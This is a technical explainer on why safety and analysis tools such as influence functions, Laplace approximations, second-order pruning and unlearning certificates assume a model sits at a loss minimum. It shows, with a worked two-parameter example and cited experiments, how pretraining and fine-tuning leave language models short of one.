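# Safety tools that assume a trained model is at a minimum of its loss

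## What it means for a trained model to be at an optimum

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on average over a particular set of data. A language model's loss on a passage is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. An optimum, or minimum, is a setting of the weights at which no small change to them lowers the loss.

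Many tools for examining a finished model assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss. The best known are influence functions, which estimate how a model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. The Laplace approximation (a way of attaching uncertainty to the weights) also assumes this, as do pruning methods that choose which weights to delete, certificates that an update has removed the effect of some data, and several measurements of the loss near the trained weights. The assumption simplifies the algebra because the gradient term drops out, and a single formula can then answer a question that would otherwise take thousands of retraining runs.

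Developers seldom train large models that far, as the next section shows. The phrase "at an optimum" also combines four separate conditions, and a model can meet some but not others.

### Slope and curvature

θ denotes the list of all the weights, and L(θ) denotes the loss. The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of L, with one number per weight giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, updates θ at every step by subtracting g multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. A stationary point is a setting of the weights where g is zero, so gradient descent started there would never leave.

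The Hessian H is the square matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to write out. Software can still multiply H by any chosen vector with a few times the computation needed for a gradient, so practical methods use these products instead.

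Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, such that moving along one changes the slope only in that direction. The curvature in each direction is its eigenvalue. The loss bends upward where the eigenvalue is positive and downward where it is negative. Where the eigenvalue is zero, the loss has no bend that second derivatives can measure.

Slope and curvature together give an approximation to the loss near θ. For a small change δ,

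L(θ+δ) = L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

with an error that shrinks faster than the square of the length of δ, and no error at all if the loss is exactly quadratic. At a stationary point the middle term vanishes, and most of the tools rely on that cancellation. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant*, make the step in the open. Before deriving their pruning rule they assume a zero gradient and a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, and then they delete g·δ.

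If some gradient remains, the deleted term g·δ is larger than ½ δᵀHδ for small enough changes, because halving δ halves g·δ but quarters ½ δᵀHδ. The shortened formula therefore has its largest relative error for the smallest changes.

### Four conditions under one name

At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole data set is zero. The gradients of individual examples are generally not zero, but they cancel. A stationary point need not be a minimum. If the Hessian there has eigenvalues of both signs, the point is a saddle, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. *Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots* (2019) points out that such a point can occur at any value of the loss.

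A minimum therefore also requires that the Hessian H have no negative eigenvalues. In his 2021 lecture notes, *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse classifies stationary points by the eigenvalues of H. The point is a minimum if all are positive, a maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative. If some are zero and the rest positive, the second derivatives don't determine which kind of point it is. His example is −w⁴ at w = 0, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the point is a maximum.

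Away from stationary points, the size of the gradient and the sign of the curvature vary independently. High on the side of a bowl-shaped loss surface, the gradient is large and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. Papers on influence functions often report a nonzero gradient and a Hessian that isn't positive definite as a single problem. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), for example, goes straight from early stopping to a Hessian that is often singular (has a zero eigenvalue) or has negative eigenvalues. Stopping early can leave such a Hessian, but it doesn't have to.

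Having no zero eigenvalues is a stronger requirement. When every eigenvalue is positive, the minimum is isolated, meaning that any small move away from it raises the loss. By contrast, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x², every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum, and the eigenvalue along that line is zero. Neural networks routinely have such valleys because they have more weights than the data determine and because different weights can compute the same function. In a network of two linear layers, for example, multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves every output unchanged. Grosse expects a typical Hessian during training to have some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many zeros.

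Positive definiteness (all eigenvalues above zero) matters to any tool that inverts the Hessian, since inversion divides by each eigenvalue. It is also easy to assume by accident. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) states that the Hessian is positive definite if the weights are at a local minimum, and gives incomplete convergence as an example of why it might not be. But a minimum guarantees only that no eigenvalue is negative. If the loss at the minimum is flat in some direction, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and further training would not change that.

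A penalty on large weights can make every eigenvalue of the Hessian positive. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) reports this result from exact Hessians of small networks with 769 and 3,841 weights, trained with such a penalty. The smallest eigenvalues ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.0009 across three data sets, so inverting the Hessian still magnifies some directions a thousandfold or more.

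The last condition is that the loss in the formula is the one that training minimized. Suppose training minimized L plus a penalty ½c‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum of this total, the gradient of L alone is −cθ, which is not zero, and longer training would not change that. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by including any penalty in the loss. An auditor who lacks the training corpus and substitutes a sample of similar text has a similar problem, because weights that make the gradient zero on one data set generally do not make it zero on another.

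Even with the right data and penalties, the loss L differs slightly from the one that gradient descent effectively follows. As the learning rate η shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes a smooth flow downhill. After time η, this flow has moved the weights by −ηg + ½η²Hg, plus smaller terms, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of L. One real step moves them by −ηg. The two agree to second order if the flow runs on L + (η/4)‖g‖² instead, because the extra term has gradient (η/2)Hg, which cancels the ½η²Hg. Barrett and Dherin derived this correction in 2021, and *Learning the identity* (2026) gives the short version used here.

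The gradient of the corrected loss is g + (η/2)Hg, which is zero wherever g is zero, so every stationary point of L is also a stationary point of the corrected loss. The correction changes the path training takes, so it affects where an unfinished run is and, when there are many minima, which one a finished run reaches.

### The Newton step and the Newton decrement

If the gradient is not zero, the expansion gives an estimate of how far away the stationary point is. Setting the gradient of the quadratic model to zero gives g + Hδ = 0, so δ = −H⁻¹g, which is called the Newton step. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, where the gradient has component gₕ, the step has length |gₕ|/h, so a small gradient in a nearly flat direction can mean the stationary point is far away.

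Substituting the Newton step into the quadratic expansion of the loss gives a predicted decrease of ½ gᵀH⁻¹g, called the Newton decrement. (Some textbooks use that name for the square root of gᵀH⁻¹g.) Each eigenvector of H contributes gₕ²/(2h) to this decrease, where h is its eigenvalue and gₕ is the component of the gradient g along it.

Both quantities are exact for a quadratic loss and good estimates near a minimum of a smooth loss. Both also require all eigenvalues of the Hessian to be positive. The Newton step leads to the stationary point of the quadratic model, which is a maximum if every eigenvalue is negative (TU Berlin lecture slides, *Newton Method & Steepest Descent*). If some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, that point is a saddle, and the decrement no longer measures an achievable reduction in loss.

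### Two substitutes for the Hessian

The simplest way to make H invertible is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue, turning H into H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Koh and Liang (2017) used damping in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that brought influence functions into deep learning. Their image classifier had not converged after 500,000 training steps and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added λ = 0.01. λ has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. If it is only slightly larger, the damped matrix has an eigenvalue close to zero and its inverse becomes very large.

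Koh and Liang, as well as Barshan and colleagues, describe damping as corresponding to an ordinary penalty on the squared weights. This is correct for the curvature, but a penalty ½λ‖θ‖² also adds λθ to the gradient, so weights that were stationary before would no longer be stationary. Bae and colleagues instead measure the penalty from the trained weights θ*, as ½λ‖θ − θ*‖², which adds the same curvature but no gradient at θ*. A damped calculation therefore penalizes movement away from the trained weights, and the penalty matters most in directions where the loss itself barely rises.

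The other substitute is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A network turns weights into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number, so the chain rule splits H into two terms. The first term combines the curvature of the loss in the outputs with the first derivatives of the network. The second combines the curvature of the network with the slope of the loss in the outputs, which for the usual losses is the residual, the gap between prediction and target. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first term. If the loss is convex in the outputs (bowl-shaped, like squared error or the standard language-model loss), the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any setting of the weights. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so many implementations damp it too.

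A model with one weight shows how the Gauss-Newton approximation can be wrong. Let the output be w², the target 1 and the loss ½(w² − 1)². At w = 0.5 the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1 while the true curvature is −0.5, so the approximation has the wrong sign. At w = 1, where the model fits its target, both equal 4. Grosse notes that the part of the curvature Gauss-Newton drops vanishes when the loss on each training example is separately at its lowest. A model can be at the exact minimum of its average loss without meeting this condition, and a language model cannot meet it because it cannot predict every next word with certainty.

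Both substitutes repair the matrix but leave the gradient unchanged, so if training stopped before the model reached a minimum, the model is still not at one after either substitution.

### A two-parameter example

The following loss has two weights and is simple enough to check by hand:

L(x,y) = ½·10·x² + ½·0.01·(y − 5)².

The loss has its minimum at (0, 5), where it is zero. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 along x and 0.01 along y, both positive, and training minimizes this same loss. Three of the four conditions hold exactly, but the remaining one, a zero gradient, may not.

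Gradient descent starts at (1, 0), where the loss is 5.125, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 0.1·10 = 0 along x and by 1 − 0.1·0.01 = 0.999 along y. So x reaches 0 in one step, while y takes about 223 steps to reach 1, where training stops. A larger learning rate would help little, because x diverges at any rate above 0.2. Bringing y within 0.05 of its target would take about 4,600 steps from the start.

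At the stopping point (0, 1), y has covered only a fifth of the distance to its value at the minimum. The gradient is (0, −0.04), and the loss is 0.08, compared with zero at the minimum. The run still looks finished by the usual signs: training has removed 98 per cent of the initial loss, the gradient's length has fallen from about 10 to 0.04, and another step would lower the loss by only 0.00016.

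The Newton step from here is (0, 4), which lands on the minimum, and the Newton decrement is 0.04²/(2·0.01) = 0.08, which equals the remaining loss. If a gradient of the same length pointed along x, the decrement would be 0.00008, a thousand times smaller, so the length of the gradient alone is a poor guide to convergence. Damping of 0.01 barely changes the curvature along x but doubles it along y, so the damped step covers only 2 of the remaining 4 units.

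Real networks show the same pattern. Grosse trained a small linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, with penalties chosen so that its layers should settle on particular axes of the data. The loss quickly came close to its minimum, but the axes took far longer to emerge. He measured a curvature at the optimum of 1.36 in a direction that rescales the weights and 0.0004 in one that rotates them.

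### Which tools use which conditions

The table lists the conditions that each tool's standard derivation uses, before any repair. Influence functions need all four, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually fail to meet the requirement of a positive-definite Hessian at a true minimum. The local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks around a minimum, is designed to allow for flat valleys. Quantization, listed with pruning, means storing each weight with fewer digits.

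| Tool family | Zero gradient | No negative eigenvalues | No zero eigenvalues | Loss is the one minimized | Use in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracing a model's behaviour to training examples; finding mislabelled or poisoned data |
| Laplace approximation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with any penalty treated as a prior belief about the weights | Flagging outputs that deserve little confidence |
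| Second-order pruning and quantization | Yes | Yes | Where the method inverts the Hessian | Yes | Compressing a model while preserving its tested behaviour |
| Unlearning certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bounding what remains of deleted private or hazardous data |
| Local learning coefficient and related sampling measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Detecting changes in a model's internal structure during training |
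| Calibration and data reconstruction from the zero-gradient equation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies; testing whether weights leak training data |

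## Where pretraining leaves a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model. After each batch of text from a huge training set, an optimizer uses gradients to adjust the model's weights so that they give more probability to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that came next. When pretraining ends, the model fails at least three of the four conditions for an isolated minimum: the average gradient over the training data is not zero, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, and the quantity that training was reducing is slightly different from the data loss. Researchers have measured the curvature much more thoroughly than the gradient, for which most of the evidence is indirect.

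### Training ends when the budget does

Developers usually fix the number of training tokens in advance, because the learning-rate schedule depends on it. A common schedule raises the learning rate during a short warm-up, then lowers it along a cosine curve that reaches its final value at the last planned step. Developers choose the number of tokens to fit their computing budget, so training ends whether or not the gradient has reached zero.

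*Manacá-1B* (2026) documents one such run, for a Brazilian Portuguese model with about a billion weights. The run was close to compute-optimal, meaning that it split its computation between model size and amount of text in nearly the way that gives the lowest loss. The loss on held-out text never started to rise, and the developers thought more tokens would probably have lowered it further. The learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak, so the optimizer was still changing the weights when training stopped.

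Large training runs also tend to use most of their text only once. The optimizer computes each batch's gradient at the current weights, and later steps change those weights. Influence functions assume that the average gradient over all the training text is zero at the final weights, but the optimizer never computes that average.

### Why the logged gradient is a poor guide

The length, or norm, of the gradient can rise near the end of a long training run. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient norm more than doubled late in the run. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect.

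A rising gradient looks like a model moving away from a minimum. But the log shows the gradient of one mini-batch, the small sample of text used in a single step. If the gradients of single examples scatter around the full-data gradient g with total variance V, the gradient of a batch of B examples has an expected squared length of

‖g‖² + V/B.

At the stopping point of the two-parameter example, g has length 0.04. If V and B were both 100, the typical logged length would be 1.0008 there and 1 at the exact minimum.

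Defazio argues that minibatch noise and the scale set by the network's normalization layers dominate the gradient norms logged in language-model training. These norms should not approach zero even near a minimum, because the gradients of individual examples cancel only when averaged over the full dataset.

The noise can also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measures it in several sizes of OLMo2, a family of open language models. Starting from random weights, the researchers moved the weights by increasing distances, in directions chosen to resemble training, and measured how far mini-batch gradients scattered around a fixed large-batch gradient. The scatter increased with distance, and the fitted growth exponent was higher for larger models. The measurements used constructed points, not checkpoints from a finished run, but they show how a logged gradient norm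 could rise while the full-data gradient falls.

A direct test needs a much larger batch. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) reports training GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, for a million steps. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers computed a gradient on a batch of 100,000, which they call the full-batch gradient although it covers only a sample of the training text. Its norm hardly decreased while the loss kept improving. The norm fell for BERT, another early language model, when they used AdamW, the optimizer most language-model developers use. It rose for an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

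Tran and colleagues interpret the ImageNet result as a sign that the model was moving further from a stationary point, but the gradient norm alone doesn't show this. If the curvature rises as fast as the gradient, the Newton step stays the same length. The GPT-2 result is better evidence that the gradient remained well above zero, but it comes from one small model of an old design.

### How weight decay sets the gradient's length

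Defazio traces the late rise to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength c, one step of gradient descent changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg − ηcθ, where g is now the mini-batch gradient.

A normalization layer rescales whatever enters it to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer therefore changes none of the network's outputs. The loss is constant along the line from the origin through those weights, so their gradient is perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the weights after one step is

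(1 − ηc)²‖θ‖² + η²‖g‖².

Decay shortens the weights and the perpendicular gradient step lengthens them. The two effects balance when 2ηc‖θ‖² = η²‖g‖², if we ignore a tiny term in (ηc)². The steady ratio is then

‖g‖/‖θ‖ = √(2c/η),

or √(2λ/γ) in the paper's own symbols.

For an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the predicted ratio is √0.002, about 0.045. If the learning rate falls to 0.001, the predicted ratio rises tenfold, to 0.45. When Defazio trained a ResNet-50 classifier at the first setting, the normalized layers started with different ratios and soon settled at the predicted one. Under a cosine schedule, their ratios followed the rising prediction until near the end, when the learning rate fell too fast for them to keep up.

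The balance involves the mini-batch gradient, so it would hold even if the full-data gradient were zero and only noise were pushing the weights outward. The doubling in the 120M model therefore isn't evidence that the model was moving away from a minimum. In an experiment that supports this reading, scaling the decay strength down in proportion to the learning rate removed most of the rise and also gave a lower loss. The experiment doesn't fully match the derivation, because it treated every linear layer except the last as though it were normalized, while transformers, the networks behind language models, don't have a normalization layer directly after every block of weights.

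### What comes to rest when weights decay

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay with coefficient c is equivalent to adding the penalty ½c‖θ‖² to the loss. Where the weights θ stop changing, the gradient of the data loss is −cθ, and the gradient of the loss with the penalty included is zero.

This repair fails for normalized weights. Their data gradient is perpendicular to θ, so it can't equal −cθ unless the weights are zero. Shrinking them always lowers the penalty and never changes the data loss, so the combined loss has no minimum at any nonzero setting of these weights. Only the gradient steps, which lengthen the weights, keep them from shrinking to zero. In the steady state their length stays constant, but each step still rotates them by about √(2cη) radians, or 0.0045 at the first ResNet setting.

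Shrinking normalized weights also increases the curvature of the loss. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, prove that multiplying these weights by α multiplies their block of the Hessian by 1/α². Halving the weights quadruples this curvature and doubles the gradient without changing the model's predictions. When they trained a transformer with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens, stronger weight decay produced more frequent sudden jumps in the loss. In small networks trained to classify digits, the jumps appeared only with normalization. Such rescaling doesn't change the Newton decrement, because the changes in gradient and curvature cancel, which is another reason to prefer it to the gradient norm.

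AdamW divides each weight's gradient by aᵢ, a running measure of the size of that weight's recent mini-batch gradients, but does not divide the weight decay. The average update to weight i is therefore zero when the data gradient is about −c·aᵢ·θᵢ, where c is the decay coefficient and θᵢ is the weight's value. If c is 0.1 and θᵢ is 0.5, the data gradient at that point is 5 per cent of the size of that weight's typical mini-batch gradient.

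The matching penalty is ½c∑aᵢθᵢ², with a different strength for each weight. An auditor who adds the ordinary penalty ½c‖θ‖² to the loss of an AdamW-trained model will still find a nonzero gradient, even if the run had come to rest. The correct penalty depends on aᵢ, which includes gradient noise and so varies with the batch size. Public releases of model weights often leave out the optimizer's records. AdamW's division also limits the data's contribution to each weight's update to roughly one unit, so a weight at rest can't be much larger than 1/c. Defazio cites a 2024 result by Xie and Li for this limit.

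### Negative curvature throughout training

Wherever the data gradient of a normalized layer is not zero, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. To see why, let u be the layer's weights, g their data gradient and H their block of the Hessian. Normalization makes g·u = 0 at every u. Differentiating this gives g + Hu = 0, so uᵀHu = −g·u = 0. If H had no negative eigenvalues, uᵀHu = 0 would imply Hu = 0 and therefore g = 0.

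The same equation implies that −H⁻¹g equals u if H is invertible. A Newton step on that layer alone therefore doubles its weights without changing any prediction.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they asked what the optimizer would do if the loss were exactly its local quadratic approximation. On a quadratic, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the stationary point along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the eigenvalue, or curvature in that direction. The displacement therefore grows if the curvature is negative or greater than 2/η.

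If h is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and the weights swing back and forth with growing amplitude. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent tends to push the largest eigenvalue up to about 2/η and keep it there, a state they named the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues extend the definition to mini-batches and AdamW. A run is at the edge of stability if its learning rate is close to the largest one at which the quadratic model, restricted to directions of positive curvature, stays bounded. In one illustration the quadratic model stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

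If h is negative, the factor is greater than 1 at every learning rate, so a smaller rate slows the growth but can't stop it. The researchers measure the negative curvature with saddleness, the size of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the largest positive one. A run is at the edge of convexity if it has a negative eigenvalue but its saddleness is small. They observed this state at all the model sizes, batch sizes and schedules they tried, with saddleness below 0.1 after warm-up. Real training remained stable, so higher-order terms omitted from the quadratic model must be limiting the growth.

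Lowering the learning rate affects the two ends of the Hessian's spectrum differently. Runs left the edge of stability for good after a large enough drop, but after a smaller one the curvature could grow until they were back at it. Runs with small batches were often not at the edge of stability even before the drop. Negative eigenvalues, however, remained widespread whatever the schedule. A final checkpoint is therefore likely to be away from the edge of stability but still have negative eigenvalues, which are the worse problem for any tool that needs a Hessian without them.

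Researchers usually find extreme eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which estimates them from repeated products of the Hessian with a vector. Running it on one mini-batch exaggerates negative curvature, because each batch has its own directions of downward curvature, which partly cancel when batches are averaged. The expected smallest eigenvalue of a batch is therefore at or below that of the full data. When Cai and colleagues compared ten batches at one checkpoint, the top eigenvectors agreed closely, but the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular to one another.

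The paper's own method draws a new batch at every step. It adds a trial amount of positive curvature in all directions, repeatedly applies the resulting gradient-descent update to a vector, and checks whether the vector explodes. The smallest added amount that prevents an explosion estimates the size of the most negative eigenvalue. The mathematical guarantee assumes that a negative eigenvalue exists, so it supports the estimate of that eigenvalue's size better than it rules out detecting one when there is none.

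For AdamW, the researchers measured the Hessian after rescaling it by the optimizer's per-weight divisors and then adding the weight decay to every eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue in this modified matrix implies one in the plain Hessian, because rescaling the axes can't change the sign of the curvature along a direction and adding the decay only raises the eigenvalues. But the ratio of 0.1 need not hold for the plain Hessian, and influence functions and pruning methods generally start from that matrix or an approximation to it.

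Even a saddleness of 0.1 would need heavy damping to repair. In the two-parameter example, the largest eigenvalue is 10, so cancelling a negative eigenvalue a tenth as large would take damping of at least 1. That is a hundred times the curvature along y, and it would cut the Newton step in that direction from 4 to 0.04.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They obtained each Hessian-vector product by shifting the weights slightly forwards and backwards along the vector and subtracting the two gradients. This method avoids computing second derivatives and works on a model spread over many processors. The spectrum had very large negative eigenvalues, which they take to mean that steep downhill directions remain and that the model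 has not memorized the text.

The result is weaker evidence about pretraining than its scale suggests. The researchers computed the loss on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. OpenAI has not published the training data, so this is probably not the loss that training minimized. OpenAI also trained the model further after pretraining. A small sample biases the smallest eigenvalue downward, for the reason just given. The researchers call the plot only indicative.

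They ran just ten Lanczos iterations and skipped the usual step that keeps the vectors perpendicular, because of memory limits. This is a smaller worry for the sign of the curvature. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos estimates never fall outside the range of the true eigenvalues, so stopping early understates the most negative one, and vectors that lose their perpendicularity mainly produce duplicate eigenvalues. On Pythia-160M, a small model with public training data, using 30 times as much of that data hardly changed the spectrum. The size of the shift mattered more: a clear structure appeared only for shifts between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the 120B measurement used 0.0001. (The same paper finds large errors in block-diagonal approximations of the Hessian, a matter for the tests of influence scores.)

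For a model whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, critical sharpness measures curvature with less compute. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, define it as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update would raise the loss. Finding that rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

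For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. In the two-parameter example, the gradient at the stopping point is entirely along y, so the critical sharpness is 0.01 even though the largest eigenvalue is 10. The measure can therefore miss sharply curved directions that the gradient doesn't point along, and it can't show whether any eigenvalues are negative.

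Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness, a measure of curvature, in OLMo-2 7B. After an early drop, it rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The developers had planned the cosine learning-rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens but cut it off at 4 trillion. Critical sharpness kept rising through 50 billion further tokens of more selective text, over which the learning rate fell to zero. The curvature showed no sign of settling at a final value.

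This rise is expected at the edge of stability, because a falling learning rate raises the threshold 2/η. In smaller transformers trained with AdamW, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian likewise fell during warm-up, stayed near its threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate fell. Weight decay lowers the threshold only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, 2/η is 2,000 and decay subtracts 0.1 from it. Momentum (the optimizer's averaging of recent gradients) then multiplies both numbers by the same factor.

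### The river valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) gives a picture of the loss that accounts for both the steep directions and the unfinished progress. Wen, Li and colleagues set out to explain the odd loss curve that appears when developers hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it quickly at the end. The loss stays high during the constant phase, then falls sharply, often to below what a cosine schedule achieves.

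One proposal is that the loss resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Along the river, the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. A simple example is L = ½kx² − y, where k is large. The river is the line x = 0, and the loss falls steadily along it as y increases. The gradient on the river is (0, −1) everywhere, so there is no minimum.

A high learning rate moves the model downstream quickly, but gradient noise bounces it between the valley walls, which adds to the loss. In the river-valley analysis, this added loss is proportional to the learning rate, and progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far. The final decay phase lets the model sink towards the river, which removes the loss due to bouncing but adds only a little progress downstream.

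To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a 124M-parameter GPT-2 and measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints 5 billion tokens apart in the constant phase, the loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of a valley. When the second checkpoint came from a decay phase of the same length, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

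This supports the account of the valley walls. It is weaker evidence about the river, because the formal definition requires the gradient to stay above a fixed positive value throughout the region, so the theory assumes a nonzero gradient rather than deriving it. The theorems also cover only a single river direction, though the researchers expect them to extend to many.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, estimated how many directions are steep. In their simplified model, noise adds the same average loss in every steep direction regardless of its curvature, so the total added loss gives the number of steep directions. They trained GPT-2 with various final learning rates, η, and at the higher rates the validation loss followed 3.145 + 110η. By this fit, stopping at the constant-phase rate of 0.0006 would add 0.066 to the loss.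 The slope corresponds to about 5 million steep directions, or 4 per cent of the model's weights. That figure depends on treating the noise as equal in all of them and on replacing the optimizer with a simpler one. The best final rate was about 0.00005 rather than zero, because a faster decay gave the steep directions too little time to settle.

Which facts lie in the flat directions of the loss may matter for tools that trace facts to training data. Wen and colleagues suggest that near-certain associations produce flat directions and ambiguous ones produce steep directions. They built an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and proved that a city's total curvature at the minimum is one minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. The curvature is 0.5 for a city with only two names, both equally common, and about 0.02 if one name has a probability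 of 99 per cent. If real text behaves the same way, the facts a model predicts most confidently lie in the directions where training is furthest from finished.

The two-parameter example is a river valley, with steep walls along x and a slow river along y. Suppose training has reached y = 1 and each gradient along x carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the learning rate of 0.1, bouncing between the walls adds 0.05 to the average loss, for a total of 0.13. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01 for fifty steps, the loss from bouncing falls to 0.003 and the total falls to 0.082. This drop of more than a third looks like convergence, but over the same fifty steps y moves only from 1 to 1.02, and the size of the gradient along y shrinks only from 0.04 to 0.0398.

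## Where fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and early stopping leave a model

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further, first on example answers and then with preferences or rewards. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights but changes the loss, the data or both. The final weights could be at a minimum of the last stage's loss, but that stage usually stops before reaching one. There is no reason to expect the weights to be at a minimum of an earlier stage's loss, or of the loss on all the data combined.

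### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a small, chosen set of texts. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text. The loss on the fine-tuning set fell towards zero as the models memorized it. The loss on held-out text of the same kind fell and then rose, and the loss on pretraining text rose throughout. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

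The early-stopped checkpoint is not a minimum of the fine-tuning, pretraining or held-out loss. The fine-tuning loss was still falling there, and the pretraining loss was above its starting value. The held-out loss was lowest only among the points on the training path. Under gradient descent with small steps, the held-out loss stops falling when its gradient is perpendicular to the training gradient, and neither gradient has to be zero.

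Suppose an auditor wants to trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour to all the text it has seen. The relevant loss is (1 − p)L_ft + pL_pt, where L_ft is the loss on fine-tuning text, L_pt is the loss on pretraining text, and p is the share of pretraining text. At an exact minimum of L_ft, the gradient of this combined loss is p times the gradient of L_pt, so the model is not at a minimum of the combined loss unless the gradient of L_pt is also zero. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to influence functions that pool the data from several stages. If every token counts equally, p is close to 1, and almost all of the pretraining gradient remains. The largest model saw 100 billion pretraining tokens and at most 30 million different fine-tuning tokens, so p was at least 0.9997.

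Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning set reduces forgetting but doesn't make the weights optimal for the pretraining and fine-tuning data pooled together. Bethune and colleagues recommend making pretraining text 1 per cent of the mixture. By the formula they fitted for scientific papers, fine-tuning a model with 109 million weights on 9 million tokens raises the pretraining loss by about 0.27 without mixing and 0.11 with it. At a minimum of the loss on that mixture, the fine-tuning gradient times 0.99 cancels the pretraining gradient times 0.01, so the pretraining gradient is 99 times as long as the fine-tuning gradient.

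Much of the forgetting can happen early. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open models of about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) and tested their general ability on six multiple-choice benchmarks. During fine-tuning on the instruction set Tülu 3, the benchmark scores dropped quickly at the start and then stayed roughly level while the fine-tuning loss kept falling. The pretraining loss may still have been changing while the scores were level, because a model's probabilities can change without changing which option it ranks first.

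On a second data set, Anthropic-HH, models that reached the same fine-tuning loss with a higher learning rate scored lower, and their internal representations had changed more. The fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't determine how far a model is from a minimum of the pretraining loss.

Rofin and colleagues link the forgetting to the pretrained model's sharpness. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the noise. For small noise, this divergence is half the noise variance times the sum of the Gauss-Newton Hessian's eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature but can't detect negative eigenvalues or a remaining gradient. On a model with 14 million weights, it closely tracked the largest eigenvalue of the true Hessian.

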